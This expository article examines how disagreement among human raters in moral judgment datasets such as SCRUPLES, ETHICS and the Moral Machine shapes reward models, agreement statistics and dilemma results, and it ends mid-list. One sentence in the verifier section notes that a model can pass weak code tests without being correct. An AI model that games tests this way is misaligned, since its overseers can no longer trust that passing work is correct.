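# Disagreement among human raters in moral judgment datasets, and the limit it sets on moral reward signals

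## How human moral verdicts become a training signal

Moral judgment datasets are collections of short situations, each stored with people's verdicts on whether an act was wrong, who was to blame, or which of two acts was worse. Researchers use them to test whether a language model can predict what people find acceptable. Developers who want a model to judge or act morally also train the model on them, or on similar verdicts they gather themselves. People disagree about these situations, especially the hard cases, where a large minority rejects the majority's verdict. What a model can learn from the verdicts depends partly on how this disagreement enters the training data and where it is lost.

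### From a scenario to a label

A rater is a person who gives a moral verdict, and an item is the scenario, action, or pair of actions they judge. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) took its items from a Reddit forum where people recount something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Software turned the post titles into short action phrases, which the researchers matched at random to make 10,000 pairs. One pair consists of telling a mother and grandmother to quieten their toddler in a library, and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. All five raters, hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, marked the first action as less ethical.

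The researchers had screened the raters before those five votes, using a statistical tool that scores each worker's reliability by how well their answers agree with other people's. This is sensible for most labelling jobs but a little awkward for moral judgments, because a careless worker and a worker with unusual moral views can get similar scores.

The vote counts (5 to 0) estimate the label distribution, the share of raters giving each verdict. Dataset builders often store the majority label, the verdict most raters gave, as the "gold" answer. If they keep only that label, they record a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote identically. Lourie and colleagues kept both the counts and the majority label. They did the same for the full stories in the other part of their dataset. In one of these stories, the writer shut the door on an insurance salesperson before he could speak, and all seven votes put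 the salesperson in the wrong.

Some builders remove disputed items. To build ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, had workers write scenarios and other workers relabel them, then discarded those with low agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. The longer stories came from Reddit, and they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. This filtering suits their aim of a test with clear answers, and they describe ETHICS as a way to measure a model's ethical knowledge rather than to instill it. But fine-tuning on ETHICS exposes a model to very few hard cases. They also collected about 1,000 contentious stories, and fine-tuned models of the time were poor at distinguishing these from the uncontroversial ones. The best of three scored 69%, where guessing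 would score 50%.

### From labels to a reward model

Human raters' labels cover only the answers they have seen, so developers use a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, in place of the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small final layer to a language model so that it produces a single number. The training items are typically pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the rater's preferred answer marked.

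Nobody observes the scores themselves, only the choices. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

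Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older model of human choice. In that model, every answer has a fixed score, but a person comparing two answers perceives each score with some random disturbance added and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. The derivation assumes a single scale of better and worse, from which people depart at random. Moral disagreement may not fit that assumption, since two camps with opposed and perfectly steady values could produce the same counts.

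For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the model to reduce the total. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training on the library pair would push the score of the parsley above the score of the remark to the toddler's family.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero to mark where an act turns from wrong to permissible. Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer is only the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. Raters sometimes also mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on an eight-step scale in one early project at the AI company Anthropic, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training.

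Hendrycks and colleagues used the same penalty for one part of ETHICS, in which raters had ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. They then gave the fitted model a trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit three people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and leaving it alone scored −7.9. By the formula, this gap of 3.3 means that about 96% of raters would rank pulling the lever as the more pleasant option. It would be strange to read that figure as a moral verdict, because the raters had judged pleasantness rather than morality. The model also scored winning $101,000 below winning $100,000, although raters would presumably agree that the larger prize is more pleasant. A reward model therefore makes errors of its own, in addition to any disagreement in the labels.

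### From a reward model to a policy

In the last step, the policy, which is the model being trained, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal result of such a trade-off, in which the new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and β is 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely as the other.

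*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was an early experiment that used moral labels to shape an agent's reward. Software agents played 25 text adventure games in which theft and violence often go unpunished or even earn points. A classifier fine-tuned on ETHICS labels scored the immorality of each action, phrased as a sentence beginning with "I", and flagged the action if its score passed a threshold. One version of the experiment subtracted half a point of reward for every flagged action. The average harm per episode, a sum of severity grades, fell from 3.13 to 2.15, with no loss of progress in the games. A second version subtracted a large number from the agent's estimate of each flagged action's value, which nearly banned those actions, and average harm fell to 1.90.

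The researchers then replaced the classifier with the games' own moral annotations. Harm dropped to 1.26 with the half-point fine and to 0.13 with the near-ban, so much of the harm that remained under the classifier came from its errors. It was right on only 63.4% of the harder ETHICS test questions. The annotations were also human verdicts, made by a group of students who spent six months labelling more than 400,000 lines of game code under a framework that the researchers drew from several ethical traditions. The experiment therefore compares a model's generalisation from one group's verdicts with the verdicts of another group, and scores both against the second group's verdicts.

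### A proof checker and a moral judge

Moral training borrows its methods from model training more broadly, where some rewards do not depend on opinion. A verifier is any procedure that marks an answer right or wrong during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists cases where a program can do this, such as running tests on computer code, looking up a fact in a database, or checking a mathematical proof with Lean or Isabelle, which confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Lean would accept a valid proof even if every mathematician disliked it. People still choose which statement to check, and a model can sometimes find an answer that passes without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests of its code.

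A learned moral judge has only opinions to learn from, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer against a known one. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used both kinds of reward in training. For mathematics, the reward was +2.5 if the model's final answer matched the known one and −1.0 otherwise. For moral reasoning, the policy model itself judged whether the answer met ethical criteria from the dataset. The reward was +2.5 for a confident yes, −1.0 for a detected violation, and −0.5 for an uncertain result. The learning algorithm therefore receives the same +2.5 whether it comes from a calculation or from a model's reading of somebody's criteria.

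This substitution is common. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that programs can check many goals, such as appropriate refusal, only partly or not at all, and that evaluators then often fall back on language models as judges. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a language model graded the moral reasoning of agents playing a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The researchers state that they had not validated the grades against human moral judgments.

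*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an attempt to have a program check part of a moral question. A logic solver first confirmed that the duties in each dilemma conflicted, so that no compromise could satisfy them all. This proved that at least one duty had to go unmet, but left open which one should. A model then wrote arguments about the dilemmas and was rewarded according to its own pairwise judgments of their quality. The training made the model more consistent but did not improve its moral judgment.

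Written criteria help in a different way, by splitting a vague question into several narrower ones, but someone still has to write them. OpenAI, which released CoVal, a dataset of criteria written by members of the public, observes that people who rate answers to value-laden questions rarely judge correctness alone; they also weigh qualities such as empathy against directness. When a model supplies the verdicts instead of a person, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that the reward still rests on human labels or a simulation of them.

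### What a limit could apply to

The rate at which raters agree with one another may or may not limit a moral judge's accuracy, depending on what the judge is supposed to be accurate about.

The model's target could be one rater's verdict, such as what a randomly chosen person will say about the library. Lourie and colleagues point out that even an ideal predictor, given the exact split of the whole community's verdicts on every item, could not always predict a particular rater's choice. Some error is therefore unavoidable on divided items.

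The target could be the population's majority verdict. Disagreement would not limit accuracy on this target, because a judge that knew which side was larger would match the majority label every time, however narrow the split. But the target requires a specified population. The ETHICS raters were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and a majority there may not be a majority elsewhere.

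A third possibility is that the verdict represents the correct answer, if there is one. Reports of accuracy are easily read this way. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a system named Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments and report that it predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time. "Correct" there means matching what people said, and they openly describe Delphi as a descriptive model, one that predicts people's ethical judgments. If the crowd were mistaken about some practice, a model could score 100% by reproducing the mistake, while a model that gave the right answer would score lower. A checker can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, but for a moral dilemma we have only the raters' votes.

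### One hundred dilemmas

A hypothetical survey illustrates the difference between these targets. A large population of raters answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each about whether some act was wrong. Raters split 95 to 5 on each of the 60 easy questions and 60 to 40 on each of the 40 hard ones. These splits describe the whole population, not a small sample. In each group, the majority answers yes to half the questions and no to the other half, so a judge gains nothing by always giving the same answer.

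The figures are round and hypothetical, although Hendrycks and colleagues also used 95% as the cut-off for their Reddit stories. That rule would keep the 60 easy dilemmas and remove the 40 hard ones.

The splits determine how often two raters agree and how far that agreement exceeds chance, which a family of statistics called kappa measures. They also determine the prediction ceiling, the highest expected accuracy any predictor can reach on the verdict of one randomly chosen rater. The majority label is known for all 100 items, but the correct answers are not specified, so the 60% majority may be right or wrong on each of the 40 hard cases.

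## How agreement is measured and what moral datasets report

The simplest measure of agreement is pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on an item. If a share p of raters answers yes and the rest answer no, two raters both answer yes with probability p² and both answer no with probability (1 − p)², and pairwise agreement is the sum. In the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas, an easy question splits raters 95 to 5, so its pairwise agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A hard question splits them 60 to 40, so its agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected if raters answered by flipping coins. With 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, the average is 0.6 × 0.905 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.751.

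Real datasets have a handful of raters per item instead of a whole population, so researchers measure agreement as the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer. Five raters form ten pairs. If they split 3 to 2, three pairs agree on the majority's answer and one on the minority's, so the item's agreement is 0.4.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who answered a yes-or-no survey by flipping coins would agree half the time. The kappa statistics correct for this:

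κ = (P_A − P_E) / (1 − P_E)

P_A is the observed pairwise agreement and P_E is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

The versions of kappa differ mainly in how they estimate P_E. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses how often each rater gives each answer. If one says yes to 70% of items and the other to 40%, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters and estimates P_E by adding up the squares of each answer's share of all the raters' answers. In the survey, half of all answers are yes, so P_E is 0.5 and kappa is (0.751 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.50.

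Now suppose the majority says "acceptable" on 90% of the questions of each kind and "wrong" on the other 10%. The questions still split raters 95 to 5 or 60 to 40, so pairwise agreement is still 0.751. But about 75% of all answers are now "acceptable", so chance agreement rises to 0.748² + 0.252² = 0.623. Kappa falls to (0.751 − 0.623) / (1 − 0.623), or about 0.34. Statisticians call this drop in kappa the prevalence effect.

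The lower kappa shows that the rarer verdict is harder to reproduce, even though raters are no more divided on any single question. In the balanced survey, if one rater answers "wrong", a second rater gives the same answer 75% of the time. In the lopsided survey, the second rater does so only 51% of the time, because many of the "wrong" verdicts come from dissenters on questions where most people say "acceptable". The drop in kappa makes no difference to a judge whose target is the majority verdict, and neither kappa value measures whether the majority is correct.

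*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) interprets kappa more concretely, as an estimate of the share of items that are easy. It assumes that raters always agree on easy items and answer hard ones at random, with the same mix of answers in both groups. A kappa of 0.8 then suggests that about 20% of the data are hard. Both surveys have 60 easy questions, but this method would estimate about 50 for the balanced survey and about 34 for the lopsided one. Part of the shortfall occurs because the raters do not always agree even on easy questions. The rest is the prevalence effect. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite earlier simulations in which kappa tended to underestimate the share of easy items when one answer dominated.

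They also describe a convention among computational linguists, who had come to treat a kappa of about 0.67 as the minimum and to discard whole datasets that fell below it. Most of the moral datasets discussed here would fall below it too, but it is less clear that they should be discarded, because the threshold makes sense only if disagreement is a fault in the labelling.

### When one answer is rare

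Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, deals with lopsided answers by fixing chance agreement at the value it would have if every answer were equally common. For a yes-or-no question this gives

PABAK = 2 × P_A − 1

and both versions of the survey score 0.50. PABAK for two answers is therefore just pairwise agreement on a different scale. It restores comparability between the two surveys by throwing away the information about how well the rare answer holds up.

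For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues had 13 trained undergraduates label 35,108 tweets, with at least three raters for each. The labels came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Raters marked which of the ten concerns a tweet expressed, or labeled it nonmoral. Across seven topics, Fleiss' kappa for all the concerns together ranged from 0.16, for tweets about All Lives Matter, to 0.38, for those about Black Lives Matter. Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) ranged from 0.20 to 0.52.

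The two statistics can also rank topics differently. Tweets from an earlier hate speech dataset and tweets about #MeToo had almost the same kappa, 0.19 and 0.21, but their PABAK values were 0.52 and 0.23. In the hate speech set, 4,452 of 4,961 tweets were labeled nonmoral by vote, so raters had many chances to agree that a tweet had no moral content.

Purity in the hate speech set is the extreme case, with a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.98. These figures imply that raters gave matching answers about 99% of the time and applied the purity label to only about half a percent of tweets. When one rater saw purity in a tweet, a second rater agreed about one time in ten. Hoover and colleagues conclude from the adjusted figures that agreement is reasonably high. That seems right as a description of how often raters give the same answer, but a model learning to recognize purity depends on the tweets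 that someone marked for it, and raters rarely agreed on those.

Prevalence also depends partly on how researchers choose their sample. Moral content is uncommon on Twitter, so for each topic Hoover and colleagues used word similarity to select the 500 tweets that seemed most strongly related to each moral concern, plus 500 that seemed weakly related to all of them. A random sample would have contained fewer moral tweets and probably produced lower kappas from the same raters.

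Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_O / D_E

D_O is the average distance between two answers to the same item, and D_E is the average distance between two answers picked from anywhere in the dataset. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is 0 or 1, and with plenty of data alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is more useful than kappa when some raters skip items or when the answers form a scale. A common distance for scales is the square of the number of steps between two answers, so on a five-point scale the distance is 1 between neighbouring answers and 16 between the two ends.

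Alpha is as sensitive to rare answers as kappa. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) trained a model to recognise moral content in pictures, then assigned three raters to each of 200 images to check its labels. Alpha was 0.417 for care, 0.397 for purity, 0.293 for loyalty, 0.217 for authority and 0.184 for fairness. Yet fairness had the highest share of images on which raters reached a consensus, at 94.6%, compared with 85.1% for care. Condez and colleagues attribute the low alpha for fairness to cultural and ideological differences over what is fair. A simpler explanation is that few of the images involved fairness, so raters mostly agreed that it was absent and disagreed about the few possible cases. The alpha estimates are also rough, at 0.184 ± 0.145 for fairness and 0.217 ± 0.137 for authority.

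### What the raters had to answer

The tweet and image raters classified moral language and imagery, and none had to say whether anybody had done wrong. A person can do this kind of classification without sharing the morality in question. For example, an atheist can recognise an appeal to sacredness.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) contains German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor, labeled by whether they moralize, meaning that they use a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" counts as moralizing, while a neutral description of research into child poverty does not. Raters who disagree about eating meat can still agree that the first example moralizes. Two raters with a background in linguistics judged each passage, and their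 Cohen's kappa was 0.71.

A second kind of question is about other people's opinions. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, built a collection of 292,000 short rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers wrote the rules in response to everyday situations, and other workers labelled them. The labellers recorded the judgment contained in the rule, from very bad to very good, rather than their own verdict on the act. They then estimated how many people would agree with that judgment, choosing among five bands from "almost no one" to "universally true". The researchers could therefore keep unpopular opinions in the data and mark them as unpopular.

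Agreement between labellers is different from moral agreement. The instructions gave "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example for the middle band, where people naturally disagree. A supporter and an opponent of abortion could both choose that band and count as agreeing. Two supporters could choose different bands if one of them lives among people who think alike.

Most of the rules have only one labeller, so nobody can calculate agreement on them, but 400 rules have 50 labellers each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these 400 and reported an alpha of −0.032 for the estimates of how many people would agree. The exact figure is doubtful because the standard formula cannot give an alpha below −1/(50 − 1), or about −0.02, when every rule has 50 answers. Either some answers were missing or the calculation was different.

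A true value near zero would mean that two estimates for the same rule were no closer together than two estimates for different rules. This could happen even if labellers mostly agreed. Forbes and colleagues had told the writers to explain the basics of good behaviour as if to a five-year-old. If most of the resulting rules were widely accepted, labellers would place nearly all of them in the top one or two bands, and the differences between rules would be too small to distinguish from the differences between labellers.

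In the third kind of question, raters choose what somebody should do. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave three raters 100 everyday dilemmas adapted from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students, and must either report it or stay silent. Each rater chose an option, read about the bad consequences of both, and chose again. The raters also said which option was better for a particular person in the story, regardless of which was morally right. In this dilemma, the vote favoured reporting the bullying, though they judged silence better for the friend.

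Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 for the raters' first choice, 0.36 for their choice after reading the consequences, and 0.92 for who would benefit. On the first choice, the three pairs of raters agreed on 65, 65 and 68 of the 100 dilemmas, which implies that all three raters agreed on 49. All three agreed on 52 after reading the consequences, and on 94 when judging who would benefit.

This is the cleanest comparison in the group because the same raters judged the same dilemmas. The reported figures also imply that chance agreement was close to 0.5 for every pair on each of these questions, so rare answers cannot explain the gap. The raters evidently understood the stories, because they nearly always agreed about who would gain, but they disagreed about what to do. Consequences seem to have settled few of these disagreements, although a net change of three dilemmas is too small to measure their effect.

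Shafiei and colleagues decided each dilemma by a majority vote of three raters, and they apparently treat the winning option as the ethically right one when they compare it with the option that benefits the person. The vote was 2 to 1 on roughly half the dilemmas. Such a vote is weak evidence of what a larger population would say, and concluding which option is right from what that population would say requires a further argument.

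| Source | What raters answered | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues | Which moral concerns a tweet expresses | 13 trained undergraduates, at least 3 per tweet | Fleiss' kappa 0.16 to 0.38 and PABAK 0.20 to 0.52, by topic |
| Condez and colleagues | Which moral concerns an image expresses | 12 people, 3 assigned to each image, 1 excluded | Krippendorff's alpha 0.184 to 0.417, by concern |
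| Becker and colleagues | Whether a passage moralizes | 2 people with a background in linguistics | Cohen's kappa 0.71 |
| Galarnyk and colleagues, using Social Chemistry 101 | How many people would agree with a rule | 50 crowd workers per rule | Krippendorff's alpha −0.032 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | What to do in a dilemma | 3 people | Fleiss' kappa 0.32, then 0.36 after reading the consequences |
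| Shafiei and colleagues | Which option benefits a person in the dilemma | The same 3 people | Fleiss' kappa 0.92 |

### Training and choosing raters

Training usually raises agreement, which is its purpose in a classification task. A rater who misunderstands "purity" should learn what the researchers mean by it. The undergraduates who labelled the tweets attended repeated training sessions, and in the early stages they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. Hoover and colleagues warned, however, that chasing agreement could artificially inflate measured agreement while suppressing real variation, and they discouraged raters from adopting rules of thumb that would match other people's answers at the expense of their own judgment.

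Becker and colleagues tested the influence of experience more directly. Five people read the same detailed instructions and judged 150 passages. Two student assistants who had worked on the project for a few months found moralizing in 23% to 24% of the passages. Three experts, whose time on the project ranged from one year to more than two, found it in 38% on average and agreed with one another more than the students did. The researchers conclude that the everyday notion of moralizing is narrower than their technical one. One of the experts led the project, so some of the experts' agreement probably came from having developed the definition together.

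Their corpus also shows that two raters can agree and still both miss something. After the first round of labelling, which produced the kappa of 0.71, three experts rechecked the test passages marked as not moralizing. They found 278 more cases of moralizing among the 1,584 test passages. The researchers could call the earlier labels mistaken because they had a written definition to check them against.

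Training raters is harder to define for moral verdicts. A manual could clarify the facts of a dilemma or the meaning of the answer options. If it also included rules for when loyalty to a friend outweighs a duty to report bullying, the raters would agree more, but the agreement score would then measure how well they had learned the manual writer's view.

Choosing the raters can have a similar effect. Condez and colleagues excluded one of their 12 raters because that person's answers hardly varied. Such exclusions, like the screening of raters for SCRUPLES, can remove honest raters along with careless ones. Of the 13 undergraduates who labelled tweets, ten placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale and two on the conservative side, so their agreement is a poor guide to how much a politically mixed group would agree.

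### Removing disputed items

The most direct way to raise agreement is to discard the items on which raters disagreed, as ETHICS does with its 95% rule for Reddit stories. A story that just passes has a pairwise agreement of 0.905, and if the verdicts were evenly balanced, a collection of such stories would have a kappa of at least 0.81. That kappa would follow from the selection rule and would not measure how often people agree on moral questions in general.

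Few datasets have 100 votes per item. More often, a researcher has two to five raters and keeps the items on which they all agreed. In the survey of 100 dilemmas with evenly balanced verdicts, two random raters per question would be expected to agree on about 75 questions, including 21 hard ones where their answers happened to match. Five raters would all agree on about 50 questions, only three or four of them hard. Requiring five matching answers also excludes about 14 of the 60 easy questions, because a single dissenter is enough to remove a question.

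If new raters answered the 50 surviving questions, their pairwise agreement would be about 0.88 and their kappa about 0.76, up from 0.50 for the full survey, even though nobody had changed their mind. If the researcher calculated agreement from the original five raters after filtering, it would be perfect by construction, so the figure is informative only if it comes from the full survey.

A few of the surviving labels would also be misleading, and no one could tell from the data. When five raters agree on a question that splits the population 60 to 40, there is about a 12% chance that all five hold the minority view, in which case the dataset would contain a unanimous label that most of the population rejects.

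A dataset with a lower kappa can have less of this contamination among its agreed items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculated limits on it under their coin-flip model. If two raters label 1,000 items and agree on 900, with a kappa of 0.8, up to 13.8% of the agreed items could be hard cases the raters matched on by luck, at 95% confidence. If five raters label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, the most likely kappa is only about 0.64, which is too low by the usual convention, but at most 5% of the 660 are such cases.

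They recommend testing models only on the agreed items and reporting the estimated contamination. Otherwise researchers may read too much into small differences between models. With 125 coin-flip labels among 900 test items, two equally good models could differ by up to 35 correct answers by chance. They also worry that training on hard items may cause errors on easy ones. Hard items tend to resemble one another, so a model may learn a pattern from their arbitrary labels and wrongly apply it to easy items.

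These arguments are good if people label hard cases at random. The researchers had some evidence of this in their own field, since people who had marked metaphors in a text sometimes withdrew the markings when they looked again four to eight weeks later. But on a moral question, the 40% may be as settled in their view as the 60%, in which case their answers are not noise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also say that the correct label of a hard case cannot be determined under the current theory. They contrast this with medicine, where even a patient who is hard to diagnose presumably has a definite condition. People disagree about whether moral dilemmas have correct answers in the same way. If they do, a dataset that filters out hard cases omits the questions on which a moral judge would be most useful, and a high score on it is no evidence of how well the judge would answer them.

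Filtering can also happen before anyone votes. The workers who wrote the rules for Social Chemistry 101 could mark a situation as dark, disturbing or controversial and decline to write about it. Agreement statistics don't include the disagreement those skipped situations might have caused.

### Letting raters say they are unsure

An "unsure" option can raise or lower agreement, depending on who uses it and how the researcher counts the answers. If a fifth of the people on each side of the survey's 40 hard questions chose "unsure", the 60 to 40 split would become 48 to 32, with 20 unsure. Counting "unsure" as a third answer would lower pairwise agreement on these questions from 0.52 to 0.37, and agreement over the whole survey from 0.751 to about 0.69. If the researcher discarded the unsure answers instead, the remaining raters would still split 60 to 40 and agreement would not change.

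However, doubt may not be spread evenly. If half the raters on the minority side choose "unsure" and no one else does, discarding those answers leaves a split of 60 to 20, or 75% to 25%. Agreement rises to 0.625 on the hard questions and to 0.79 over the whole survey. The hard questions then look easier than they are because half the dissenters are no longer counted.

Labellers of Social Chemistry 101 could skip a rule by marking it as confusing, vague or low quality, and did so for 2% of rules. This option mostly identifies badly written rules. It doesn't let raters record that a rule is clear but they cannot decide whether it is right.

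### Which figures can be compared

The decision and benefit figures from the 100 dilemmas can be compared directly because they share the same raters, dilemmas and rate of chance agreement. Almost no other pair of figures in the table shares all three.

The kappa of 0.71 for spotting moralizing came from two linguists with a detailed definition to apply, while the 0.36 for choosing an action came from three people deciding about the bullying teacher without one. The difference therefore doesn't show that people agree twice as much about moral language as about moral decisions. The near-zero alpha for Social Chemistry 101 is even less comparable because it measures agreement on guesses about public opinion. The 95% threshold in ETHICS is the share of voters on the winning side of a selected story, so it isn't equivalent to a kappa of 0.95, which would be agreement beyond chance over a whole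 dataset.

Even for the same kind of task, similar agreement figures do not establish that the raters were similarly reliable. Condez and colleagues describe their alphas as consistent with those from earlier moral labelling of tweets and Reddit comments, and in some cases higher. But their raters looked at pictures, in which the various moral concerns may have been more or less common than in the tweets, and a difference in prevalence alone can move kappa from 0.50 to 0.34 in the survey.

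The rate of unanimous agreement depends on the number of raters. When raters are drawn at random from the same survey population, two agree on 75% of questions, all three agree on 63%, and all five agree on 50%. Kappa and pairwise agreement do not systematically fall as raters are added, but they are less precise when there are few raters or items.

The meaning of "majority label" varies. Hoover and colleagues accepted a label if at least half the raters applied it, so two votes out of four were enough. Most of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election had four raters. Among the labels accepted from an even number of raters on that topic, 61% were applied by exactly half of them.

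The safest way to compare datasets is to use the raters' votes. If a dataset includes every rater's answer to every item, or at least the vote counts, as SCRUPLES does, anyone can calculate pairwise agreement, find how common each answer was, and see what a filter would remove. A published kappa alone isn't enough to recover these figures. A kappa of 0.34 could come from the lopsided version of the survey, with its 60 easy questions, or from a balanced survey in which every question splits raters about 79 to 21.

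## What cross-cultural dilemma studies found

Most of the moral datasets described so far used only a few raters per item and drew them from a small part of the world. Researchers who study life-and-death dilemmas have recruited much more widely. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone.

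### The Moral Machine's dilemmas and visitors

In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. The visitor sees two pictures, one for staying on course and one for swerving, and clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, fit or overweight, high or low social status, and women or men. The other three are whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

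A session consists of 13 dilemmas, two on each of the six character factors and one generated entirely at random. The other three factors vary in every dilemma, so a visitor who spares a girl instead of an old woman may be reacting to the traffic signal. Awad and colleagues can still estimate the effect of age, because old and young characters have the signal in their favour about equally often across millions of random combinations.

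The visitors were a self-selected sample. About 70% of those who described themselves were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, the researchers reweighted the answers to match census figures on age, sex, income and education. The strongest effects changed little and stayed in the same order. This correction assumes, for example, that the older women who took part think like the older women who didn't.

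A worldwide average also depends on how countries are weighted. The raw data give the most weight to countries with many visitors, such as the United States and Russia. Equal weights would make Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population would give China and India the most weight. Awad and colleagues consider each choice justifiable and open to criticism. Someone therefore has to choose the weights for any judge meant to follow humanity's majority verdict.

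### What an effect of 0.49 means

The study's main statistic is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one feature of the group changes, averaged over all the other features. For age it is

AMCE = P(spare the group, if it is the younger one) − P(spare the group, if it is the older one)

and the result was 0.49. It would be easy to read this as 49% of people favouring the young, which would make them a minority. But each age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, and the visitor spares exactly one of them. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1 and differ by 0.49, which makes them 0.745 and 0.255. Visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these decisions.

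Age was one of the three strongest factors, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives. The preference for staying on course was much weaker, at 0.06, which means visitors chose to do so about 53% of the time.

The size of an AMCE depends on which groups the researchers pair. If half the age dilemmas had paired young people with young people or old people with old people, age could not have affected those choices, and the AMCE for age would have been about half as large even if the visitors' views were the same.

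### A positive effect without a majority

The 74.5% is a share of decisions, and the share of people who favour the young could be quite different. Suppose 100 visitors each judge the same number of age dilemmas. Forty of them always spare the young. The other 60 care mostly about traffic signals and who is in the car. These features determine 80% of their choices, and half of those choices spare the young. In the remaining 20%, these visitors spare the old, so they spare the young 40% of the time overall.

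Suppose 40 of 100 visitors always favor the young, and the other 60 favor the old in 60% of their decisions. The young then win 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of decisions, and the AMCE is +0.28, even though most visitors lean towards the old. The 40 affect the average more because age decides every one of their choices.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) raised this problem in political science, where researchers use similar experiments to study how voters choose between candidates who differ in several ways at once. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, they showed that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference even when every voter chooses rationally.

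The problem is more serious for some Moral Machine results than for others. If most visitors leaned towards the old, they would spare the young less than half the time. Even if everyone else always spared the young, the young would win less than 75% of decisions, and the AMCE would stay below 0.5. The actual figure of 0.49 is only just under that limit. For most visitors to have leaned towards the old, nearly half would have had to spare the young every time, with the rest almost indifferent. That is hard to believe, so most visitors probably did favour the young. (The calculation gives each visitor equal weight, whereas some played many sessions, but the researchers found similar effects when they used only each visitor's first complete session.)

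A weak effect, such as the published AMCE of about +0.06 for staying on course, does not establish what most visitors prefer. Awad and colleagues mention that visitors could adopt a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. If 10% of visitors did this and the other 90% preferred swerving by 52 to 48, the AMCE would also be about +0.06.

### Where countries differ

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and calculated all nine effects for each. They rescaled every effect to show how far a country was from the average country, then used a clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It produced three large clusters:

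- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
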